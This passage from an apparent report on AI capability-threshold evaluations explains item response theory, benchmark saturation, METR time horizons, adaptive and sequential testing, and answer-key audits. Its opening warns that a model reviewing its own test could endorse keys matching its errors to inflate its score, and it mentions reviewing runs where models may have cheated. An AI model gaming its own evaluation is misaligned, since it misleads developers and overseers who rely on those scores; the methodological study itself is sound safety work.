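Letting a model review a test it will take is especially risky. It may approve keys that match its own mistakes and dispute keys that contradict them, which would raise its score. A model from another developer is better but may have learned the same errors from the same sources. The developer should use models only to suggest items for review, hide their verdicts from the experts until the experts have answered, and keep the review records out of training data.

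### Tests that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam and the SWE-bench tests because they could read the questions. A developer may have to keep its threshold tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let the items leak into training data. Outsiders then can't find the mistakes, so the developer has to maintain the tests itself. Even owners of public tests have been slow to do this. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that most owners agree that measurement should be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

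One remedy is to give a government institute or an independent evaluator access to the whole test, including the stored answers of models and specialists. Its experts could audit the test blind and publish the number of items they reviewed, the error rate, their rule for counting an item as faulty, and the scores before and after correction. None of this would reveal a hazardous question. The auditor should choose the experts itself and exclude anyone who wrote items for the test, though this may be difficult for some pathogens because so few people are qualified.

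A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each version before testing a model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and for a file like this, it does not in practice reveal the contents. An auditor who later received the test could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not changed any keys after seeing the score.

If no outsider can see the secret test, the developer could ask the test's writers to produce harmless items by the same process and publish those for anyone to check. The error rate in the published items would give a rough estimate of the rate in the secret test. The estimate would probably be too low, because more people know enough to catch a mistake in an ordinary biology question before it is published.

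## Why a score near the top gives only a lower bound

A developer that has corrected every answer key can still learn little from a score of 98%. The model answers almost every item correctly, so the developer can't see where the model's ability ends.

### Information per item

The simplest item response curve, in which equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success equally, is the logistic curve:

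p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

Information measures how much an item narrows the estimate of ability. It equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the result. On a steep curve, a small change in ability has a large effect on the score, and with a small variance, chance hides less of that effect. On the logistic curve, the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), which gives:

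information per item = p(1 − p)

SE of ability = 1 / √( n × p(1 − p) )

An item that the model gets right half the time provides 0.25 units of information. One that it gets right 98% of the time provides about 0.02, less than a twelfth as much. For 100 equally difficult items:

| True score | SE of the score | SE of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 units |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 0.25 units |
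| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 units |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 0.46 units |
| 98% | 1.4 points | 0.71 units |

As a model's score rises from 80% to 98%, the error in the score falls by almost two thirds, while the error in the ability estimate nearly triples. A chart with error bars in percentage points therefore shows the shortest bars for the models whose ability the test measures least precisely. A developer would need about 820 items to measure ability at a score of 98% as precisely as 100 items measure it at 80%.

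Real tests mix easy and hard items, but this gives only limited help. Suppose a model faces 10 items that match its ability, 30 that are three units easier and 60 that are five units easier. It will score about 93%, and the 10 hard items will provide nearly 60% of the information. If its ability rises by three units, the information from the whole test falls by almost nine tenths. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model on the fact that items provide less information as they become too easy. As models improve, the useful part of a test shrinks to its hardest items, and few people can write replacements for them.

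### Scores of 98 and 100

The 95% interval for 98 correct answers out of 100 runs from 93.0% to 99.8% by the exact method, which is safer for scores near 100%. The interval is less than seven percentage points wide, but the odds of a correct answer are 13 to 1 at the lower end and about 410 to 1 at the upper end.

On the ability scale, the interval around a score of 98 is 3.4 units wide, compared with 1.0 for a score of 80. It extends 1.3 units below the estimate and 2.1 above it. In the earlier example, good graduate students averaged 68% on the virology test and working specialists 80%, a gap of about 0.6 units, which is less than a fifth of the width of the interval around 98.

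A score of 100 out of 100 puts a lower limit of 96.4% on a model's true accuracy but no upper limit on its ability. A model that misses one item in 50 on average would get a perfect score about 13% of the time. A model that misses one in a million would almost always get a perfect score too, so the result can't distinguish between them.

### What this does to a trigger decision

Suppose a test covers basic knowledge that anyone troubleshooting virology experiments must have, and a model exactly at the capability threshold would get 99% of such items right. A score of 96 or less on 100 items rules out that a model has reached the threshold, because a model at the threshold would score that low only about 2% of the time. Any higher score, even a perfect one, is inconclusive, since a model exactly at the threshold would get a perfect score 37% of the time. The developer of a strong model can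 therefore expect only an "undetermined" result, however often it repeats the test. Anthropic describes this situation in biology as a "zone of ambiguity."

If the cut score is instead 80%, a score of 98% clearly supports the verdict "above", but the developer doesn't know how far above. This matters when a policy has a second, higher threshold, as OpenAI's does with Critical above High. It also matters when the developer allows for growth in ability between tests. One unit of added ability raises a score of 50% by 23 points but a score of 98% by only 1.3 points, so a large improvement can look like noise.

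### Tests that are too hard

The same arithmetic applies at the bottom of the scale. A model that gets 2 of 100 items right has a true score between 0.2% and 7.0%. If a model gets none right, the test sets no lower limit on its ability.

If the items are much harder than the threshold requires, a model that has reached the threshold may fail nearly all of them. If such a model would get 2% right, then by the 3/n rule, a score of zero rules out that the model has reached the threshold only if the test has at least about 150 items.

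A hard test also gives little warning. If a model's ability rises by one unit with each release, its score on equally difficult items could go from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Observers would see months or years of apparent stagnation, then a surge, then a plateau, even though ability rose steadily.

Guessing makes a test even less informative near the bottom of its scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so lucky guesses hide the few answers a weak model knows. For a model that knows 5% of the answers, guessing cuts the information per item from 0.048 to 0.006.

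### Label errors near the ceiling

Wrong answer keys do most damage at the top of the scale. Assume, as before, that each item has a 10% chance of a faulty key and that a model matches a faulty key 5% of the time. The developer knows these rates but not which items are faulty. Dividing the squared slope of the observed score by its variance gives:

| True score | Information per item, no label errors | Information per item, 10% label errors |
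|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.204 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The faulty answer keys remove less than a fifth of the test's information when a model's true score is 50%, but more than two thirds when it is 95%. A model with a true score of 95% is marked wrong on about 14 items in 100. Faulty keys cause 9 or 10 of those, so the few that reflect the model's ability are hard to distinguish.

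An audit therefore helps much more on a test that models have nearly mastered. If experts find the faulty items and drop them, the information at a true score of 95% nearly triples, to 0.043 per original item. At a true score of 50%, the same audit raises the information by only about 10%.

Label errors also remove the upper bound at lower scores. On a test with these error rates, even a perfect model averages only 90.5%. A measured score of 90 out of 100 has an exact interval from 82% to 95%, which corresponds to true scores of 91% and above. The model may therefore have mastered the whole test, although a reader who assumes the answer key is correct would conclude that it had a tenth still to master.

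### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the subject. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still score far below that level, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when a better kind of model arrives.

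Their saturation index compares the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

index = exp( −( (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference )² )

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high at 0.9 or more.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error in the formula in an unusual way. They replace the number of items, n, with its square root, so a 100-item test counts as 10 items and a 10,000-item test as 100. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with the actual item counts the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. This convention has a large effect on the index. If the best model scores 98% on a 100-item test and the fifth scores 95%, the index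 is 0.87, which is high, but it would be 0.26, which is low, if the formula used all 100 items.

Of the 60 text-only benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high. The ranking of benchmarks is fairly robust, with a correlation of 0.92 between the version of the index that uses the square root and the one that uses the full number. But only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories under both versions, so the finding that nearly half are highly saturated depends on this particular index. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling and ignores its distance from a perfect score, so some of the 29 may have stagnated well below the top. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, likewise interpret the result as evidence that top scores have bunched together, not as support for any universal cutoff.

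Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties that go with saturation:

- **Age.** The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend alone was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they analysed all the properties together. The other was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. That is partly built into the index, because the standard error shrinks as items are added.
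- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated but also older, so the comparison can't establish that expertise was the cause.
- **Private test sets.** Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for private benchmarks in general would run from 7% to 93%.

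The private-test result shouldn't persuade a developer to publish its items, since the other reasons for secrecy still hold.

The index also depends on how far apart the top models score, whereas a trigger decision depends on whether a given model's ability is above the cut score. Suppose the top five models score between 89% and 91% on a 400-item test with a cut score of 80%. The index is about 0.96, which counts as very high saturation, yet the interval around each score lies entirely above the cut score, so the test is enough to show that all five models have crossed it. Suppose instead that the best model gets every item right on a 100-item test and the fifth best gets 80. The index is only about 0.08, because the two scores are far apart, but the test gives no upper bound on the best model's ability. A developer needs the standard error of ability at its own cut score, which does not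 depend on how other companies' models perform.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete show the loss of an upper bound in real data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the prediction comes from a logistic curve:

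p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is an item response curve in which the difficulty is the logarithm of human time, t, and the ability is the logarithm of the horizon, h. The slope, β, can differ between models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs easy tasks that a model can do and harder ones that it can't, to bracket the model's ability.

In January 2026, METR had few of the harder tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate was 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Most of the drop in the upper end came from adding the long tasks, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times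 for the rest.

The improvement did not last for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a blog post about the result, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* attributes the wide, lopsided interval to this shortage of long tasks, which is easy to miss in a suite of 228 tasks.

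The curve shows why the upper end went so high. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, meaning METR expected it to succeed at four in five tasks of that length. Given the curve's slope, it would succeed at about 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in METR's suite. A model with the same slope and a 50% horizon of 66 hours would succeed at about 61% of them. Even with 31 independent tasks, the standard error on such success rates would be about 9 points. The actual uncertainty was larger because some of METR's tasks come from the same families and METR has to estimate the slope from the same data, so it could not exclude the longer horizon.

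Suppose a policy had set a capability threshold at a 40-hour horizon. Opus 4.5 would have been judged "below", because its entire interval is under 40 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate was less than a third of the threshold, but the verdict would have been "undetermined" because its interval contains 40 hours.

When data are scarce near the top, the estimate depends more on the analysts' assumptions. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the few real failures had made the fitted curve too shallow, which raised the horizon estimate. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had scored high on a few machine learning tasks among them.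 METR still thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and most of the alternatives it tried gave estimates within its published intervals.

Too few hard tasks had distorted an earlier estimate in the other direction, making it too low. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. According to the critique, the conclusions people were drawing at the time rested on just 14 tasks.

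Human task times are also uncertain, but METR treats them as exact when it calculates its intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

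Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a developer sets its margin as a multiple of the time horizon, such as "a factor of two below the threshold", the gap in ability will depend on where the threshold is.

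In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The same page explains why METR doesn't report the length of task at which models succeed 99% of the time. Estimating that length would take many more tasks, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken ones. If 2% of tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

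METR replaced the picture in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, well past the 16 hours at which the old measurements became unreliable.

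The update also showed a floor effect. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This supports the conclusion that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but it can't show whether one model is closer than another to designing a useful evaluation, since they all got the same result.

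### Cybersecurity tests

Tests of hacking skill have saturated especially fast. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes older tests as narrow puzzles, such as scripted hacking challenges and searches for known bugs, which models like Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 now solve easily. David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated".

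Saturated tests no longer help a developer rule out that a model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold. They can still confirm that a model has the basic skills, but most frontier models now have them. For instance, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench gave OpenAI only a lower bound on the model's ability, so the company had to test it on harder targets.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

Scores on a test can stop rising for reasons other than mastery. The answer keys may be wrong, the models may run out of time or computation, or the remaining items may be too hard for every current model. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, where scores plateaued because of faulty grading. They also note that testers rarely have good estimates of a benchmark's noise or ceiling. A developer can obtain both for its own test.

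| Cause of the plateau | What the misses look like | Score on audited items | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has mastered the test | Few, and different on each attempt | Close to 100% | None |
| Label errors | The same items on every attempt, often with the same answer from several models | Rises to nearly 100% | Little or none |
| Budget too small | Runs that end at the time or token limit | Stays below 100% | Rises |
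| Items beyond current models | The same items, with varied wrong answers | Stays below 100% | Little or none |

(A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and testers often cap the number it may use.)

Repeated attempts are the easiest check, because the developer usually has them already. They aren't enough on their own, since a model may fail an item every time either because the key is wrong or because the item is too hard. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failure is therefore common even on sound tasks. It is more suspicious when unrelated models agree on an answer that differs from the key, or when the model fails an item much easier than others it passes.

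For tasks with an automatic grader, the developer can submit a solution that experts have confirmed is correct. If the grader rejects it, the fault is in the test. For written questions, the developer needs a blind audit of both the answers marked correct and the answers marked wrong.

To check whether the time and token limits are holding the score down, the developer can keep doubling them until the score stops rising. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens and reviews runs in which the model may have cheated. A plateau at a small budget doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with a larger one.

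The developer should change the answer keys and the time limit separately. Anthropic changed both at once on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Four runs would have separated the effects, with the original and corrected tasks each tested under the original and longer time limits.

Refusals can also produce a plateau. A model trained to decline hazardous questions may refuse a fixed share of a virology test, and marking those refusals wrong counts them as a lack of knowledge. The developer can count the refusals and rerun those items on a version of the model without that training. If the score then rises to 98%, refusals were holding it down. The test itself now limits the score, and only harder items can show how far the model's ability extends.

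## Designing a test that is sharp at the threshold

A trigger decision depends mostly on how well the test measures models close to the capability threshold, so the developer should match most of the items to that level of ability. The test should also include a smaller number of harder items for stronger models that would otherwise score near the maximum.

### The design steps

1. List the topics and skills that the threshold covers, and decide how many items each should get.
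2. For each topic, write items that a model exactly at the threshold would get right about half the time.
3. Add harder items as headroom for models beyond the threshold.
4. Estimate each item's difficulty by giving the draft test to models and specialists.
5. Add up the information that the items provide at the threshold, and compare it with what the decision requires.

The developer aims for half because an item then provides the most information, 0.25 units compared with 0.048 for an item that the threshold model gets right 95% of the time. To measure ability at the threshold with a standard error of 0.25 units on the ability scale, the developer would need 64 of the harder items or about 340 of the easier ones.

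The writers don't have to match the target difficulty exactly. An item that is one unit too easy or too hard still provides 0.197 units of information, about four fifths of the maximum. An item that is off by two units provides 0.105.

Because a model can guess on a multiple-choice test with four options, the best items are those that the threshold model gets right about 68% of the time, and each provides only 0.155 units of information. Questions that require a written answer provide about 1.6 times as much, if the developer can grade them reliably.

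The virology test with its 80% cut score is too easy by this standard. If specialists replaced its items with ones that a model at the threshold would get right half the time, the cut score would fall to 50%, but the required ability would stay the same. Readers used to school exams may find a 50% cut score lenient, so it helps to publish the specialists' own score next to it.

### Headroom

If all 100 items are at the threshold, a model four units above it will get 98% of them right, and the developer again has a saturated test. The table compares that design with one that has 60 items at the threshold, 20 that are two units harder and 20 that are four units harder.

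| Model's ability | SE of ability, all 100 items at the threshold | SE of ability, 60 at the threshold and 40 harder |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 0.20 units | 0.24 units |
| Two units above | 0.31 units | 0.27 units |
| Four units above | 0.75 units | 0.35 units |

The headroom slightly reduces precision at the threshold but halves the error for the strongest models. Whether that loss of precision is acceptable depends on the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.6 units, the gap between good graduate students and working specialists in the earlier example. At error rates of 5% for missed crossings and 20% for false triggers, the standard error must be no more than 0.6 / 2.49, or 0.24 units, which requires about 17.2 units of information. The mixed design provides 17.4, which is just enough. If it had fallen short, the developer would have needed more items at the threshold, because the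 hardest 20 contribute almost no information there.

A Wright map is a chart that puts test items and test takers on the same scale. It shows a developer whether the items cover the whole range of ability or bunch up in one part of it, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains.

### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

The simple logistic curve treats every item as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Most AI researchers who estimate difficulties use a version with one more parameter:

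p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The new parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. Information becomes a²p(1 − p), so an item with twice the discrimination provides four times the information at its peak. Software takes a table of which models got which items right and searches for the values of a, b and θ that make those results most probable.

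Two models with the same number of correct answers can then get different ability estimates, because a correct answer to a highly discriminating item counts for more. A developer that reports ability estimates should explain this so that readers understand why equal scores led to different verdicts.

An item's difficulty is estimated from models' answers, just as a model's ability is estimated from its answers to items. If N independent models have abilities close to an item's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is at best about 1/√(0.25N) when the item's discrimination, a, is 1. That is 0.45 units for 20 models and 0.22 for 80. Models with abilities far above or below the item's difficulty add very little information.

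Few models are close to the frontier, so there is little data on hard items. A public table of results for Humanity's Last Exam, the test that Phan and colleagues introduced, covers 19 AI systems and 1,792 questions but contains only 39% of the possible results. About seven answers per question are too few to bring the standard error of a question's estimated difficulty below about 0.7 units. A developer can add respondents by running earlier checkpoints of its own model or giving a model a smaller budget. But related models share strengths and weaknesses, so ten checkpoints provide much less information than ten independent models.

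In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated the problem under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. The classical fitting methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

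Selecting the items that look best makes the problem worse, because some of them look good by luck. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these curves to 192 models' answers on eight benchmarks of safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. To test whether the estimates were stable, they split the models into two halves and fitted the curves to each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. On another benchmark, the figure was 38%. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A developer that selects items by discrimination should use such priors and check the selected items on models that were not used to select them.

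If no model has solved an item, the data show that it is hard but not how hard, so the fitted curve gives all such items roughly the same difficulty. Until some model solves a few of them, the developer has only the writers' judgment of which are hardest. That judgment has some value. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which item estimates from models' answers had a rank correlation above 0.8 with experts' predictions.

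### One scale for several abilities

The curve has a single θ, so it assumes that one ability explains success on every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data badly, while three explained 77%. On the virology test, a model could be excellent at recalling published protocols and poor at interpreting photographs of failed cell cultures. Its single ability estimate would then depend on how many items of each kind the specialists wrote.

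*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore calls for careful validation before anyone treats a score as a measure of a single ability. One check is to estimate ability separately for each main skill and see whether the models rank in the same order on each. If they don't, the developer needs a cut score for each skill and a rule for combining the verdicts.

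Specialists' results raise the same problem, because items that people find hard are often easy for models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

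This matters for a threshold defined as specialist skill, because an item that half of specialists get right may be one that nearly every model gets right. The developer can set the cut score at the specialists' average over the whole set of items and estimate each item's difficulty from models' results. An item is then well placed if models that score near the specialists' average get it right about half the time.

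### Choosing items while the test runs

Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the answers so far. The program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the item that provides the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. It stops after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. Licensing exams for nurses work this way.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the method to AI. They estimated item parameters for six public benchmarks from the results of 102 language models, then used adaptive tests to follow six other models through their training. One measure was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 items per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places for adaptive selection and 20.0 for random selection.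 With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so adaptive selection had lost most of its advantage.

Adaptive selection also picked fewer items with wrong answer keys. A random selection of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, while an adaptive selection contained 0.01. Mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination, so the program rarely picks them. Adaptive selection does not replace an audit, because an item's low discrimination shows up only after many models have answered it.

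Zheng and colleagues tested 38 models with 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam for medical students. More than 40,000 students had already answered the questions, so their difficulty for people was well established. The adaptive test used an average of 37 questions, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set.

Most of that saving came from accepting a larger error and stopping once the estimate was precise enough. Choosing the items well reduced the test length by about a third. In the study's simulations, adaptive selection needed 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random selection needed 89.

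In the same study, the adaptive test needed about 23 items for models in the middle of the scale but about 70 for the strongest, because it ran short of hard questions. OpenAI's o1 got 90% of its items right, whereas a well-matched adaptive test should produce about 50%. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, well below o1's estimated ability of 2.25, so no selection method could have matched the test to o1.

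Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that on three of the eight safety benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) included the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to bioweapons. Its items varied more in discrimination than those of the other five benchmarks in the study, so a few items accounted for most of the test's ability to separate the models. Adaptive selection cut costs by at least 80% on every benchmark where it could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.9.

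A shortened benchmark may not be reliable enough for a trigger decision, though. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and warn that a subset of items can preserve the overall ranking of models and still reverse the order of two close ones. They also report that selecting items based on older models' answers can lose its advantage when a new model is much stronger, which is when a developer most needs the test.

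To decide whether a model has crossed a single threshold, a developer can use a fixed set of items with difficulties near that threshold. These items are the most useful whatever the model's ability, so adaptive selection would add little. A fixed set is also simpler, and giving every model the same test makes the results easier to compare and audit. Adaptive selection is worthwhile when the developer also wants to know how far above or below the threshold a model is, and already has a large set of items with known difficulties. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that such a set may not exist for new or safety-critical tests.

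### Stopping when the verdict is clear

A developer can also use fewer items by ending the test early. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

Suppose the developer wants to tell a true score of 80% from one of 70%, with a 5% chance of error each way. A test of fixed length needs about 199 items. Wald's test goes as follows:

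1. Start a running total at zero and give the items in random order.
2. For each correct answer, add ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134.
3. For each wrong answer, subtract ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405.
4. If the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, stop with the verdict "above". If it reaches −2.94, stop with the verdict "below".

The running total measures how much more probable the answers are if the model's true score is 80% than if it is 70%. At a total of 2.94, they are 19 times as probable at 80%. The test can reach a verdict after as few as 8 answers if all are wrong, or 23 if all are correct.

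The average test length is the average finishing total divided by the average change per item. A model at 80% gains 0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.026, per item. It finishes at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so its average finishing total is 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by the unrounded gain gives about 103 items. The same calculation gives about 94 for a model at 70%. The total usually overshoots the limit slightly, which adds a few items, so the test takes roughly 95 to 105 items on average, about half the fixed length.

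With the error rates used earlier (5% for missed crossings and 20% for false triggers), the test uses about 50 to 70 items on average, compared with about 110 for a fixed test.

The saving is smallest for the models that are hardest to judge. Testing a model with a true score of 75% takes about 160 items on average, and more than a quarter of such tests run past 199. Ling and colleagues report the same pattern for early stopping in general, where close cases sometimes need almost the whole test. The developer should therefore set a maximum length and record any test that reaches it as "undetermined".

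Wald's error rates hold only if the items are independent draws from the same pool, given in random order, and the model does not change during the test. If several items share a scenario, the developer should treat them as one unit. The developer must also fix the two true scores, the error rates and the limits before seeing any answers.

It is easy to break that last condition by accident. If a tester calculates an ordinary 95% interval at five equally spaced points during a test, and plans to stop as soon as the interval excludes the cut score, a model exactly at the cut score will trigger a stop about 14% of the time, not 5%. The score at stopping is also a biased estimate, because tests tend to stop when chance has pushed the score to one side.

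Early stopping reduces the number of items that must be run and graded, but the developer still has to write enough for the longest test the stopping rule allows. It can save a lot of work on long hacking tasks that experts must grade by hand. For written questions that a program grades in seconds, the main benefit is that unused items stay unseen and can go into a later test.

### Credit for partial success

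Long tasks provide little information if the model gets credit only for finishing. Suppose a task has five steps and a model at the threshold completes each with a 60% chance, independently of the others. It finishes the whole task only 8% of the time. The developer can score the task in three ways:

| Scoring | Information per task |
|---|---|
| Credit only for finishing | 0.34 units |
| Credit for each step until the first failure | 0.55 units |
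| Credit for every step, restarting the model from a correct state after a failure | 1.20 units |

The last method provides more than three times as much information as the first. It needs a prepared starting point for each step, such as the data a successful earlier step would have produced. The table assumes the steps are independent at a given ability. If they are correlated, the gain shrinks in line with the design effect, as it does for items that share a scenario.

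A developer can also grade the quality of an answer on a continuous scale, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to such scores. But rubrics add noise because graders disagree, which is partly why Zheng and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions. If two graders mark a sample independently, the developer can measure how much of the extra information is lost to disagreement.

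Partial credit misleads when the threshold concerns finishing the task. A model that always completes four of the five steps but never the fifth averages 80%. So does a model that finishes four tasks in five and gets nothing on the rest. If the threshold is about working without human help, only the second model has shown the dangerous ability, but the first may be more dangerous if the threshold is about helping a person who can already do the fifth step.

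Easy steps can also dominate the average. A model might earn half the credit on a hacking task just by scanning a network, which free software can already do. The developer can avoid this by giving credit only for steps that would be real progress for an attacker, and by reporting the share of finished tasks next to the graded score.

### Linking tests on one scale

No single test covers every level of ability, but a developer can place an easy test and a hard one on the same scale by using models that have taken both. Suppose a model scores 90% on test A and 40% on test B, and that all items follow the simple logistic curve. The model's ability is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 units, above A's difficulty and 0.4 units below B's, so B is 2.6 units harder than A. A newer model takes only B and scores 80%, which puts it 1.4 units above B and 4.0 above A. It would have scored about 98% on A, too close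 to the maximum for the developer to measure its ability well.

When the developer converts a cut score from test A to test B, the error in the link between the tests adds to the error in the model's estimated ability. If both tests have 100 items, the standard error of the 2.6-unit gap is about 0.39 units with one linking model and 0.2 with four. With an ability error of 0.24 and a link error of 0.2, the total is √(0.24² + 0.2²), or 0.31 units. Writing more items for only one of the tests will not remove the link error.

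Shared items, like shared models, can put results from two tests on one scale. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) compares students who took AI-written exams with students who took questions from standardized tests. It puts the two groups on one scale by using questions from a pre-test that both groups took as anchor items. A developer replacing its virology test could keep 20 old items in the new version as anchors.

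The best-known linked scale in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks, giving each a difficulty and a slope, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

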